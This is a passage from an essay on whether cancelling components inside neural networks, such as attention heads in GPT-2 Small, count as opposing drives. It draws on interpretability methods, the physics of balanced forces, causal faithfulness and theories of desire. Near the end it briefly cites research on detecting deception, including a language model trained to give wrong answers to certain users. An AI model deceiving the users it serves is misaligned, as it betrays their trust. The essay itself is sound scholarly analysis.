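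The choice of baseline also affects whether a component seems to oppose the correct answer. Suppose A is correct on half the prompts and B on the other half. Head P always pushes towards B, and head Q always pushes towards the wrong answer:

| | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to A over B when A is correct | −2 | −2 |
| Contribution to A over B when B is correct | −2 | +2 |
| Effect of zero ablation on the correct answer when A is correct | +2 | +2 |
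| Effect of zero ablation on the correct answer when B is correct | −2 | +2 |
| Effect of mean ablation on the correct answer in either case | 0 | +2 |

If A were correct on every prompt, zero ablation would give +2 for both heads. Mean ablation would give 0 for both if we averaged over those same prompts. Neither method can distinguish a bias towards B from opposition to the correct answer unless the correct answer varies across prompts.

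This doesn't make mean ablation the better method in general. If head P's constant −2 offsets a constant +2 from another head, mean ablation misses both, even though together they may fully explain a null readout. A researcher who reports opposition should therefore specify whether the component opposes an answer in general or in response to the prompt.

### More than one circuit

Several circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. On average, the neurons in each of these circuits could be consistently interpreted as logic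 gates, such as AND and OR, in about 536 ways.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number.

Two circuits can both reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly even though one includes a pair of neurons that cancel and the other leaves both out. The claim that the circuit contains opposing parts can therefore be true of one valid explanation and false of another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a network in which two nodes, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A alone, B alone, or both together reproduce the behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because A alone and B alone are equally small. There is still only one full network,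 however, and we can experiment on it.

Intervening on single nodes helps distinguish between the candidate circuits. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the circuit with only B does not predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so both nodes belong in the explanation. When no such interventions have been done, the paper recommends reporting every circuit that fits the data.

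Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets us predict and control the model. This may be enough for some purposes, but not for deciding whether a null readout conceals opposing drives, because two explanations can both predict the null when only one of them includes such drives.

The networks in their main experiments were tiny, and results from language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different structures were functionally interchangeable in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If so, the differences between the circuits may matter little. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not.

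*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was uncertain of its answer and less common when it was confident. When behaviour is null, the readout is zero and the model is as uncertain as it can be between the two answers. Circuits may therefore be least unique in the cases where we want to know whether contributions cancel.

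### Interventions that create an opposition

Some methods learn which part of a model's activity to patch, instead of testing heads or neurons. Distributed alignment search, for example, trains a direction so that replacing only the activity along it with activity from another prompt makes the model give that prompt's answer. Patching only the learned part often has a larger effect than patching the whole state, even though the whole state includes that part. This suggests that the rest of the state has an opposing effect.

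Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that this opposition need not correspond to any mechanism in the network. Let Δ be the difference between the states on two prompts, and let w be the gradient of the readout with respect to the state. To first order, patching the whole state changes the readout by w·Δ, while patching only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

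(w·d)(d·Δ).

If we divide the state into parts at right angles to each other, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One part's effect can therefore exceed the effect of the whole only if the effects of the other parts add up to a negative number.

In an extreme case, the prompts differ only along the first coordinate of a two-dimensional state, so Δ = (1, 0), but the readout depends only on the second, so w = (0, 1). Patching the whole state has no effect. Now divide the change into a part along the diagonal and the remainder:

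| What we patch | Change in the state | Effect on the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Part along the diagonal | (½, ½) | +½ |
| The remainder | (½, −½) | −½ |
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |

Changing the prompt never moves the second coordinate. This looks like a perfect cancellation because the diagonal patch moves that coordinate up by ½ and the remainder moves it back down. Tanyel and Ayvaz say of a similar example that the negative contribution is "not a separate mechanism".

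At 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six small language models, distributed alignment search with its usual training objective had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. In one example, a model judged a film review, and the researchers patched its activity at the word "cherished" in layer 10. Patching the whole state at that word had 9% of the effect of switching the entire input to the other review, but patching only the learned direction had 86%. Nearly all of this excess disappeared when the researchers held the later attention weights fixed, so the learned patch worked mainly by making later positions attend more to the word.

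The excess came largely from the training objective. Patching the whole of the last state before the output has an effect of exactly T, but directions trained there with the usual objective had median effects between 1.64T and 3.00T, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match T, starting from the same random values, the effects were typically within 3% of T.

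One recommended check is to compare the effect of any learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, either alone or together with one other region of the same layer. A larger effect from the learned direction is not by itself stronger evidence about the site. If only the learned direction has an effect, we shouldn't conclude that the network uses the site.

This check prevents us from overestimating what a site contributes, but it can't rule out cancellation there. Suppose two heads respond to the change of prompt, one by adding (½, ½) to the state and the other by adding (½, −½). The numbers in the table stay the same, but each row now corresponds to something the network computed separately. We therefore can't tell from the geometry alone whether the opposition is real. We also need a reason to divide the state this way, for example that different heads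 wrote the two parts.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues attributed one such excess to a normally dormant pathway in the network and called the result an illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful, partly because the learned direction lets us predict and control the model. Both sides could be right, since a direction can be useful for steering a model even if the model doesn't normally use it.

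### Controls

No single control exposes all of these artefacts. A circuit can pass a comparison with random components of the same number and type without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani found that removing the circuits they identified mostly did more damage than removing random components. But with one search method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits for other tasks. Components chosen for a different task are therefore a useful second comparison.

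To test for an opposition, we should put random groups of heads through the same selection as the real group, because sorting any group by the sign of its heads' scores gives a positive side and a negative side. We should then check whether the real group's two sides keep their signs on new prompts more reliably, and have larger separate effects, than the random groups' sides.

Testing on new prompts helps to rule out oppositions that arise by chance, but those produced by erasure or inflated interventions can persist. L0H2's score for "bottom" persisted across 300 unrelated texts. On the test prompts of one dataset, Tanyel and Ayvaz's learned directions still had effects larger than T in 223 of the 224 cases where this was possible. The new prompts should therefore differ in their correct answers as well as their wording.

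Using more than one baseline shows whether a result depends on constant contributions. Li and Subramani repeated their zero ablations using averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions. In Wang's experiments, the opposition remained after this change, but the near-perfect balance in the smallest model did not.

The most informative control is to test whether the two sides vary separately. We can score both sides on many prompts to see whether one ever changes without the other, then alter one side directly and check whether the other stays the same. The +k and −k neurons fail the first test, because their contributions always rise and fall in proportion. L0H2 and the six heads that erase its output fail the second, because the erasure nearly stops when those heads can't read that output.

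Failing such a test does not prove that an opposition is unreal. The attention head L10H7 also suppresses less when there is less to suppress, yet it affects GPT-2 Small's answers. But if one side only changes in response to the other, we have no evidence of two independent tendencies. Wang's writers and cancellers do better on the second test, since zero-ablating them separately had effects that roughly added up to the effect of zero-ablating them together.

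## Are opposing components unobservable?

Even if two groups of heads still appear to cancel after all of these controls, a sceptic can object that nobody has observed either group's contribution to the null readout. The readout is 0 with both groups in place, +2 with one removed, and −2 with the other removed. Each value is a net result in a different situation, and neither the +2 nor the −2 was measured with both groups in place. Likewise, cutting one of the crate's two ropes shows a resultant of 50 N on a crate with one rope, but nobody has observed a 50 N component while both ropes are pulling. On this view, components are only a way to predict some net results from others.

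"Unobservable" could mean that nobody can perceive a component, that nobody can measure one while the others are present, or that no evidence could ever favour an account with components over one without them. Only the third would make it impossible to justify attributing opposing drives to a model. Physicists have good evidence for quarks even though nobody can perceive one.

### What would a contribution be?

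George Molnar and Stephen Mumford, philosophers who think that things have real powers, hold that a power manifests as a contribution to an effect, not as the effect itself. When a horse on each bank of a canal pulls a barge, the barge moves straight ahead, though neither horse pulls in that direction. Molnar concludes that each horse's power makes its own contribution, which is the same whatever else is going on, and that the barge's movement combines the two.

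McKitrick (2010), in *Manifestations as Effects*, objects that believing in contributions adds a second unobservable thing, since we can't directly observe powers either. In her example, a magnet held over a pin keeps it standing on its head, and the pin falls when we take the magnet away. It is reasonable to infer that the magnet was exerting a power over the pin, but she sees no reason to believe in a contribution as well as the magnet, the pin and the power.

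McKitrick also argues that it is unclear what a contribution could be. It can't be a part or property of the barge's movement, because every part and property of that movement is due to both horses. If it is a force, it looks like another power, which would need its own contribution before it could affect anything, and so on without end. If it is the original power, no power could be present but inactive. She prefers to say that powers manifest in ordinary effects, and that one power can have different effects in different circumstances.

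Her argument does not rule out opposing components. She finds it plausible that powers contribute to effects, and denies only that the contribution is a separate entity. She could therefore say that both horses are exercising their powers on a barge that isn't moving. She would have more trouble distinguishing cancellation from gating. A cancelled head is exercising its power and a gated head is not, but the net effect is zero in both cases. If contributions are not separate entities, the difference must show up in some other effect.

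Massin believes in component forces, but he objects on similar grounds to the idea that each force causes its own acceleration, since no instrument could measure the separate accelerations. He suspects that people accept these accelerations because they are really imagining forces, which also have a direction and help determine how a body moves but are not themselves movements.

### Feeling the wind and cutting the rope

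Alastair Wilson (2009), in *Disposition-manifestations and Reference-frames*, replies to McKitrick by separating how we could know about components from what they are. We seem to perceive some of them. Someone who stays upright in a gale can feel the wind pushing, even though they don't move. But Wilson doesn't rely on this, because nobody can feel the pull in the horses' ropes or the gravitational pull of one proton on another.

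Touch is a poor guide to net forces too. Dethier points out that we don't feel the force pulling us towards the Sun, so what we feel is not the total force. Rowbottom imagines two mechanical boxing gloves that punch equally hard, one driven by a single spring and the other by two weaker springs side by side. You couldn't tell which is which from being punched, so you would have to look at the mechanism.

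Alastair Wilson thinks we know about most components by inference. We can cut one horse's rope and watch how the barge accelerates, then restore that rope and cut the other horse's. Each result equals one of the components in the original case, by elementary physics. He compares this to the way physicists learn about quarks.

The sceptic will object that the inference assumes what it should prove. Alastair Wilson accepts that the inference works only if components are the sort of thing that could exist, and he uses frames of reference to argue that they are. Someone in a suitable vehicle would see the crate accelerate as if only the right-hand rope were pulling it, so an acceleration that is a component in one frame is a resultant in another. If only resultants existed, what exists would depend on the choice of frame, which he thinks is absurd.

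This may show that components are no stranger than resultants, but it doesn't help us find them. To choose the right vehicle, we already need to know how hard the left-hand rope pulls, so we still have to cut ropes to find out.

The argument also applies only to motion. Alastair Wilson himself raises the case of a radiator heating a room while an air conditioner cools it. No frame of reference makes only the heating visible. He suggests that the heating and the cooling are really complicated patterns of acceleration among the air molecules, although in practice we couldn't say which accelerations belong to the heating and which to the cooling. A model's readout is more like the temperature of this room than the motion of a barge.

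### Measuring a force while it is balanced

Rowbottom offers a way to detect component forces without removing any of them. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed defining force by the operations we use to measure it, starting with how far it deforms a spring. Rowbottom claims only that a question is meaningful if we have a procedure for answering it, and that a deformed spring is enough to show that a force is present. He doesn't think that every meaningful concept needs a definition like Bridgman's, or that Bridgman's covers every force.

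He then describes an experiment with a cylinder and three springs:

1. Two compressed springs, at right angles to each other, push the cylinder when we release them, and we record its path.
2. We reset the apparatus and add a third spring on the diagonal, adjusted so that the cylinder stays still when we release all three. If the first two each push with 10 N, the third must pull with about 14.1 N.
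3. We remove the first two springs and make the third act just as strongly in the opposite direction. The cylinder follows the same path as in step 1.

The motion is the same in steps 1 and 3, but two springs are deformed in step 1 and only one in step 3. In step 2 nothing moves, and three springs are deformed. Rowbottom takes the number of deformed springs to settle how many forces there are. We can read the length of each spring while the cylinder is at rest, so the balanced situation itself provides the evidence for the components that the sceptic said we never have.

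Rowbottom concedes that we sometimes cannot determine which component forces are acting, but he regards this as an ordinary limit on measurement. A philosopher who accepts only resultants can reply that a scale on a spring shows a length, not a force, and that the spring's length and stored energy explain what happens when we release it. A philosopher who replies this way drops the claim that nothing in the balanced situation is measurable, and argues instead that a rival account fits the measurements equally well.

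Massin argues that balanced forces are the only ones we can measure directly. A falling scale reads zero, however strongly gravity pulls on it. To weigh an apple, we have to stop it from falling by opposing its weight with another force. We can calculate an unopposed force from a body's mass and acceleration, but we can't feel it or read it off a spring. The pressure receptors in our skin also need opposing forces, since a single force would only accelerate them. If Massin is right, instruments can directly register opposing forces but not their resultant, which is the reverse of what the sceptic claims.

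Balanced forces show up as stress, which is tension if they pull a body apart and compression if they squeeze it. In the barge example, the sideways parts of the horses' pulls cancel, so they don't move the barge, but they stretch it from side to side. To stop the barge from splitting, we would have to reinforce it along that line.

### Does stress reveal components?

The resultant-only view cannot account for stress by appealing to the resultant forces on the parts of a body, because these can be the same whether or not the body is under stress. If ropes pull each end of a rod with 50 N and the rod stays at rest, the left rope pulls the left half to the left with 50 N, and the right half pulls it to the right with 50 N. The resultant on the left half is therefore zero, as it is on every other part of the rod, since every part is at rest. The resultant on every part is also zero in a rod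 that nobody is pulling.

The resultant forces on a rod's parts therefore can't distinguish a stretched rod from an unstretched one. They differed only while the rod was stretching. The force that each part exerts on its neighbour still differs, and it is one component of the total force on that neighbour. We could instead describe the difference without forces, by saying that the stretched rod's atoms are slightly farther apart and store more energy, but we have already seen that this needs a separate quantity for each force it replaces.

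However, we can't identify every component force from stress. If the tension in the rod is 50 N, either one rope or two could be pulling on each end. Some balanced forces cause no stress at all. Rowbottom mentions that gravitational attraction and electric repulsion between two bodies with suitable masses and charges cancel at any distance, since both forces weaken with the square of the distance. Two 1 kg spheres would each need a charge of about 86 trillionths of a coulomb. If the charge is spread evenly through them, the two forces also cancel at every point inside, so neither sphere is stretched or squeezed.

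I think two spheres whose gravitational attraction and electric repulsion cancel are a counterexample to Massin's claim that every force has an observable effect, either stress or acceleration. His claim works for ropes and hands, which act on particular places on a body, but not for forces that balance everywhere within it. Changing the distance between the spheres wouldn't reveal the cancellation either, but removing the charge from one of them would, because they would start to drift together.

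### Pills and thrombosis

Statisticians face a similar problem when they can observe a system but not interfere with it. In Germund Hesslow's 1976 example, birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) directly. But pregnancy also raises the risk, and the pills prevent pregnancy. If the two effects are equally strong, women who take the pills get thrombosis as often as women who don't.

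Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, express this with linear equations. Let X stand for the pills, Z for pregnancy and Y for thrombosis, all treated as quantities that can vary continuously. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, include random terms for everything else that affects Z and Y, which the example needs because Y would otherwise always be zero:

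Z = aX + e₁

Y = bZ − cX + e₂.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (ab − c)X + be₁ + e₂.

If c = ab, then X drops out, and Y is independent of X. For example, let a = −0.5, b = 2 and c = −1. Raising X by 1 lowers Z by 0.5, which lowers Y by 1. It also raises Y by 1 directly, so the total effect is zero.

Methods that infer causes from observational data usually assume faithfulness, which means that two variables are independent only if the causal structure requires it, and not because effects happen to cancel. One defence of this assumption is that exact cancellation has a probability of zero if the strengths of the effects vary smoothly. Zhang and Spirtes note in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* that this defence is weak for systems that regulate themselves. With a thermostat, for instance, whether the furnace is on now makes no difference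 to the temperature much later.

They call a failure of faithfulness detectable if no causal structure could faithfully produce the observed pattern of dependence and independence, and undetectable if some other structure could. The failure in Hesslow's three-variable example is undetectable. Pills (X) and thrombosis (Y) are independent overall, but dependent among women with the same pregnancy status (Z). We would find the same pattern if pills and thrombosis were unrelated causes of pregnancy (X → Z ← Y).

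With the numbers above, the match can be perfect. Suppose X and both random terms are independent, and each has a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Then the rival structure

Z = −0.5X + 0.4Y + e₃,

where Y has a variance of 5 and e₃ has a variance of 0.2, gives exactly the same joint distribution of X, Y and Z. No amount of observational data could tell the two apart, but an experiment could:

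| Test | Result if two paths cancel | Result under the rival structure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare women whose X differs by 1 | No difference in Y | No difference in Y |
| Compare women with the same Z whose X differs by 1 | Y differs by 1 | Y differs by 1 |
| Raise X by 1 and let Z respond | Y doesn't change | Y doesn't change |
| Hold Z fixed and raise X by 1 | Y rises by 1 | Y doesn't change |
| Hold X fixed and raise Z by 1 | Y rises by 2 | Y doesn't change |

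Holding Z fixed breaks the link between Z and its causes, which choosing women who happen to have the same Z does not do. It therefore isolates the direct path, which has an effect of +1. Since the total effect is zero, the path through pregnancy must have an effect of −1. This matches the effect of X on Z (−0.5) multiplied by the effect of Z on Y (2).

Measuring more variables can help even without an experiment. Suppose we also measure the blood-clotting chemical through which the pills raise the risk of thrombosis. Pills and thrombosis are then independent both when we ignore pregnancy and the chemical and when we control for both. If faithfulness held and pregnancy were a step on the way from pills to thrombosis, pills and thrombosis would be dependent when we ignored pregnancy. If faithfulness held and pregnancy were a common effect of both, they would be dependent when we controlled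 for it. Neither prediction is correct, so Zhang and Spirtes can conclude that faithfulness has failed.

A detectable failure of faithfulness need not involve a cancellation. In another of Zhang and Spirtes's examples, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, and pressing the detonator causes the explosion, but the bite makes no difference to whether the bomb goes off. This failure is detectable, even though no causal influences cancel each other. By contrast, they find that every undetectable failure involves some kind of cancellation between several causal connections.

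"Undetectable" here means undetectable from patterns of dependence and independence. In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) note that other methods can sometimes recover the whole structure if effects are linear and the random terms are not normally distributed. They propose starting from experiments instead. They argue that cancelling paths are very likely in engineered and evolved systems, because these often have backup routes that keep something stable. For example, suppressing gene A might leave gene C unchanged because gene B compensates.

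Mazaheri and colleagues' method first changes each variable on its own, then changes it again while holding others fixed to block the alternative routes. In simulated networks with cancelling paths, it recovered most of the structure, while two methods that rely partly on tests of independence made about 15 to 19 errors per network. The method assumes that no hidden variable affects several of the measured ones and that we can set the variables at will. Setting variables at will is often impossible or unethical in medicine or social science, but it is easy in an artificial neural network.

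### What access to the weights settles

Someone with a model's weights can run the model and record each head's output before the outputs are added together. If direct logit attribution scores head A at +2 and head B at −2, both scores come from the intact run in which the readout is zero. Brown's harness measured each drive only in rats that had no reason to have the other, so this is better evidence than his. The claim that we can never measure components while they are balanced is therefore false for networks. The claim that we can't perceive them is also false for networks if reading a number off a screen counts as perceiving.

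Alastair Wilson quotes a version of the objection that Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin originally made about neural networks in 1990. They argued that when a network represents several things by adding their vectors together, the separate vectors are merely imaginary and so "can't make things happen".

The claim that opposing components are unobservable is partly right about transformers. Once the heads' outputs have been added to the residual stream, later layers receive only the total, so they would respond to +2 and −2 as they would to two zeros. A nail between two magnets pulls back on each magnet separately, so Newton's third law provides an argument for component forces. That argument doesn't apply to heads, because the layers that read a head's output don't act back on it. But it isn't needed, because each head does its own computation before the outputs are added. Programs usually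 store the result of that computation, and multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives the vector the head contributes. The score of −2 is to that extent calculated, but from a result that existed separately for that head.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also do the experiment that Hesslow's statistician couldn't. They can freeze a later component at its original value while changing an earlier one, which corresponds to holding Z fixed. Gao and Gao did this in Qwen3-4B to separate the direct path from the indirect ones. If the effects along these paths had cancelled out, the same method would have revealed them.

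Evidence can favour opposing components over a rival account, but it may not always be decisive. The weights show whether a network contains a pair of neurons with output weights of +k and −k, although no behavioural test could. They don't show whether we should divide the network into heads, neurons, paths or learned directions, and several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. A sceptic can still ask why a division into opposing parts is better than one without opposition. The answer has to come from how the network computes its output and how the parts respond when we change them.

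### What remains inferred

Even with the weights, we have to infer what a part would do alone. Alastair Wilson considers defining a component as the effect that would occur without the other influences. One of his reservations is that physics may not allow us to remove them, since quarks apparently can't exist in isolation. Similarly, a head in the middle of a transformer takes its input from earlier layers, so without them it would have nothing normal to respond to. We can remove the head and see what changes, or keep it and remove a few others, but "head B alone contributes −2" is always a claim about the head in particular surroundings. Even in those surroundings, self-repair and the final normalisation can make its contribution differ from the effect of removing it.

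We also have to infer what a component is for. Researchers can inspect the weights of L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small, and its activity on each prompt. Yet those who studied it on different kinds of text reached different views of its purpose, and they could still disagree even if they agreed on every measurement of the head.

### What outputs alone can show

People who use a model through a company's website or programming interface usually see only its outputs. In Hesslow's terms, they can set X (the prompt) and observe Y (the output), but they cannot observe or hold fixed anything in between. They can learn more than a passive observer because they choose the prompts, but if two parts cancel on every possible prompt, no prompt will reveal the cancellation.

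If the balance between opposing components varies, outputs can provide indirect evidence of them. Suppose one feature of a prompt shifts the readout by +2 when it appears alone, another shifts it by −2 when it appears alone, and the readout is zero when they appear together. This suggests cancellation, but each feature might instead switch off the mechanism that responds to the other. A user could test this by varying the strength of each feature in small steps. If the readout always equals the sum of the two separate shifts, cancellation is the simpler explanation, because the features would otherwise have to weaken each other's mechanisms by just the right amount at every step. The user would still not know which parts of the network were involved, or whether the two contributions combined in the final sum or in some earlier layer.

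Users can sometimes control one kind of intermediate step, the working that a model writes out before it answers. If the interface lets them edit that text, they can hold it fixed while changing the question. This separates the part of the question's effect that passes through the written working from the part that bypasses it, although both parts may still contain effects that cancel out.

Users who see only the chosen answers, without probabilities, can't be sure the readout is zero. If a model gives each of two answers 500 times in 1,000 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the readout is about 0.12 nats on either side of zero. Wang's cancellers in the 1B model shifted the average readout on the hierarchical task by only 0.16 nats, so a component with an effect that size could be almost entirely unopposed and the behaviour would still look null.

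## When does an opposing component count as a drive?

A drive has to be a relatively stable disposition, not just a score on one readout. With access to the weights, we can establish that one attention head adds +2 to a readout and another adds −2, but this doesn't show that the model is inclined both towards an answer and against it. A fixed bias that lowered the logit of "A" by 2 on every prompt would get the same score as the second head, and nobody would call that bias a drive to avoid "A".

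Philosophers have written far more about what it takes to have a desire than a drive, so theories of desire are a good place to start. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies three kinds of theory to AI systems, from the least to the most demanding about a system's internal workings.

### What theories of desire require

On a dispositionalist theory, a desire is a pattern in what someone would do. In Robert Stalnaker's version, you desire something if you tend to do whatever would help make it happen if your beliefs were true. If you want coffee, you will go to the kitchen when you think there is some there, and to a café when you think there isn't.

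Balanced desires are awkward for this theory. In an example from *Desires and Dispositions* (Ashwell 2009), someone wants coffee because she loves the taste, but also wants to go without it so she can sleep. If the two desires are equally strong, she may do nothing, and it isn't obvious what she is disposed to do. According to *Conflicts of Desire*, philosophers usually assume that mental states fix our dispositions only as a whole, so desires can conflict but dispositions can't. This resembles the resultant-only view of forces. *Conflicts of Desire* argues instead that the dispositions conflict too, as they seem to when we feel torn.

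An opponent can reply that a disposition must show itself in the right conditions unless something outside interferes. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if you dropped it. Philosophers call the foam a mask. Many think a mask can't be part of the object, because a glass containing something that stopped it from breaking would not be fragile. In a null model, whatever stops head A from determining the answer is another part of the same model. If masks can't be internal, the model isn't disposed towards either answer.

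Ashwell (2010) argues that we should accept internal masks. Hay fever seems to me a good example. Someone who has taken a pill for it still has hay fever, although the drug in their blood stops them from sneezing at pollen.

If any part of a system can mask a disposition, we can attribute almost any disposition to the system by imagining enough parts removed. Brain damage can make a gentle person violent, but it doesn't follow that the person had been holding back a drive to violence. Dispositionalists therefore need to limit which removals count. A natural limit is to favour changes that could ordinarily happen, such as learning something new. On that view, ablating an attention head is weaker evidence of a disposition than a prompt change that has the same effect.

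Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has a desire if its behaviour makes good sense as the behaviour of a rational agent with that desire. An interpreter learns very little from one null result, because Plato's thirsty man and a man who isn't thirsty both refrain from drinking. But if they learn that the water is safe, only the thirsty man will drink. An interpreter can therefore attribute two opposing desires to a system without looking inside it, as long as the desires don't cancel out in some circumstances. If two parts cancel in every circumstance, as neurons with output weights of +k and −k do, the interpreter has nothing to explain, and the system has no opposing desires. Dennett also requires that attributing desires to the system explain it better than treating it as a mechanism would, which rules out thermometers.

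On a representationalist theory, a desire is a state inside the system. Jerry Fodor held that such a state must meet three conditions. It must have content, so that it makes sense to ask whether the world matches it. It must cause things. And the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of it, for example that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. The theory allows for balanced desires, since two such states can exist at once and cancel each other's effects. The first condition is the hard one for an attention head to meet, because adding −2 to a readout isn't the same as representing something as worth avoiding.

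Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems have desires on all three kinds of theory. Their examples are language agents, which combine a language model with text files that record the agent's observations, plans and goals. In the simulated town of Smallville, one agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. If its file had also included a wish to spend the day alone, and it had done nothing, a representationalist could still have found both desires in the file.

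This argument doesn't extend to attention heads, which contain no such sentences. Some philosophers would reject it for language agents too. On the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so a system that can't feel anything has no desires. Eric Schwitzgebel's theory of belief also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, but he treats a being with only the other dispositions as a borderline case.

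### Pain that never shows

Hilary Putnam invented the super-spartans to refute the view that talk of pain is really talk of behaviour. They feel pain and dislike it, but the adults have trained themselves, for reasons they think important, not to wince, scream or grit their teeth. This takes great effort. They still admit, in a pleasant voice, to being in agony, but their distant descendants, the super-super-spartans, pretend not to know what the word "pain" means.

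Putnam argues that super-super-spartans are in pain even though they don't show it, because pain is a cause of behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Similarly, polio is whatever normally causes a certain set of symptoms, and a patient can have polio without them. The example also involves opposing desires. One super-super-spartan thinks he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and then that he mustn't, because it would disgrace his family. He does nothing, so an observer would record a null result.

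Representationalism easily accounts for Putnam's super-spartans, because they have the state that would normally cause screaming. Dispositionalism gives the right answer only if something inside an agent can mask its dispositions. Putnam imagines converting one super-spartan to our outlook. The convert then winces like anyone else but reports that his pains are no worse than before. The conversion removes the opposing desire by persuasion instead of surgery, and reveals a disposition that he plausibly had all along.

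Interpretationism has the most trouble with people who never flinch and don't seem to know what pain is, because the most sensible reading of them may well be that they don't feel any. An interpretationist can appeal to how they would behave after a conversion, but not if no argument could ever convert them.

Putnam's answer is to look inside the super-super-spartans' heads. Finding a pattern of brain activity that goes with pain in ordinary people isn't enough, because super-super-spartans may be built differently. It would be more convincing if a simple code turned their brain waves into coherent English, and the same code correctly revealed the thoughts of ordinary people. But he then imagines a second kind of wave, found only in the super-super-spartans, that decodes into mockery of the Earthlings who believed the first. So we have to weigh even a good decoder's output against other evidence,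 and the same is true of methods meant to read a language model's motives from its internal activity.

### Four working criteria

No theory of desire has won general agreement, but together they suggest some tests. I propose that an opposing component counts as a drive, or as part of one, to the extent that it meets four criteria:

1. **Stability.** It pushes the same way across many contexts.
2. **Outcome.** It pushes towards or away from an outcome, not just a token. If a component opposes giving away a password, it should also oppose spelling the password backwards.
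3. **Responsiveness.** Its push changes when the reasons or incentives change.
4. **Guidance.** When its opponent is gone, it guides what the model does. The evidence is better if a change of situation removed the opponent than if an experimenter ablated it.

The second and third criteria are meant to exclude reflexes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, contrast an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be doing either. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably learnt only that whining works. Smith et al. think a language model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is also likely to be following a learnt response, rather than trying to make Alice believe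 anything. To test this, they suggest changing the model's beliefs through the prompt and checking whether its actions change to match.

Each criterion has opponents. Most theories count a sudden craving as a desire, so stability is a condition on drives, not on desires in general. Responsiveness is more controversial. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, although he has no interest in hearing anything. A simple dispositionalist can say that he wants the radios on. Chris Heathwood distinguishes a mere disposition to act from being attracted to something, and the radio man has only the disposition. I would exclude him, but the criterion mustn't be so strict that it also excludes thirst, since you can't argue people out of being thirsty, even though you can change where they look for water.

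Someone who thinks that dispositions belong only to the whole system would object to the guidance criterion on the grounds that a model without head B is a different system, whose behaviour is no evidence of the original model's dispositions. A representationalist would object to the criterion because some desires never guide action, such as wanting it to be sunny tomorrow. Someone who accepts the hedonic theory would say that a component could meet all four criteria without the model wanting anything.

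We also have to ask whose drive it would be. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he wants himself. To write the story well, the model has to represent both his wish to help and his ambition. If one component pushed the text towards a warm reference and another towards a lukewarm one, they would reflect David's motives, not the model's. Marks and colleagues think the assistant a user talks to is also a character. They consider it sensible to attribute goals to that character, but are less sure that it makes sense to attribute them to the underlying network, and they leave open whether the network has any agency of its own. Before attributing a drive to the network, we should therefore check that the push remains when the model plays a different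 character.

### Do copy suppression and the cancellers qualify?

L10H7, the attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of a predicted word if the word has already appeared, and the heads that Wang calls cancellers are among the best-studied opposing components. They do poorly on these criteria:

| Criterion | L10H7 | Wang's cancellers |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Yes | Only on similar tasks |
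| Outcome | No | Unclear |
| Responsiveness | To predictions, not incentives | To examples, not incentives |
| Guidance | No | Partly |

Copy suppression is stable, at least on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues found weaker forms of it in some Pythia models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked in models of three sizes for the head that most increased the preference for the correct name over a repeated one. In each model, that head attended to the second mention of the repeated name and lowered its logit. The copying that these heads counteract was already harmful early in training, before the suppression developed. This fits the suggestion that such heads form to correct earlier heads that copy too much.

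When we remove L10H7, L11H10 partly takes over reducing repetition, because each head reacts to whatever prediction of a repeated word is left. The two heads are more like two thermostats in one room than an agent with a plan, so this takeover doesn't show that L10H7 aims at less repetition.

L10H7 also fails the test of guidance. A drive should determine behaviour when its opponent is absent, but removing the heads that promote the repeated word leaves L10H7 with less to suppress, so its effect shrinks.

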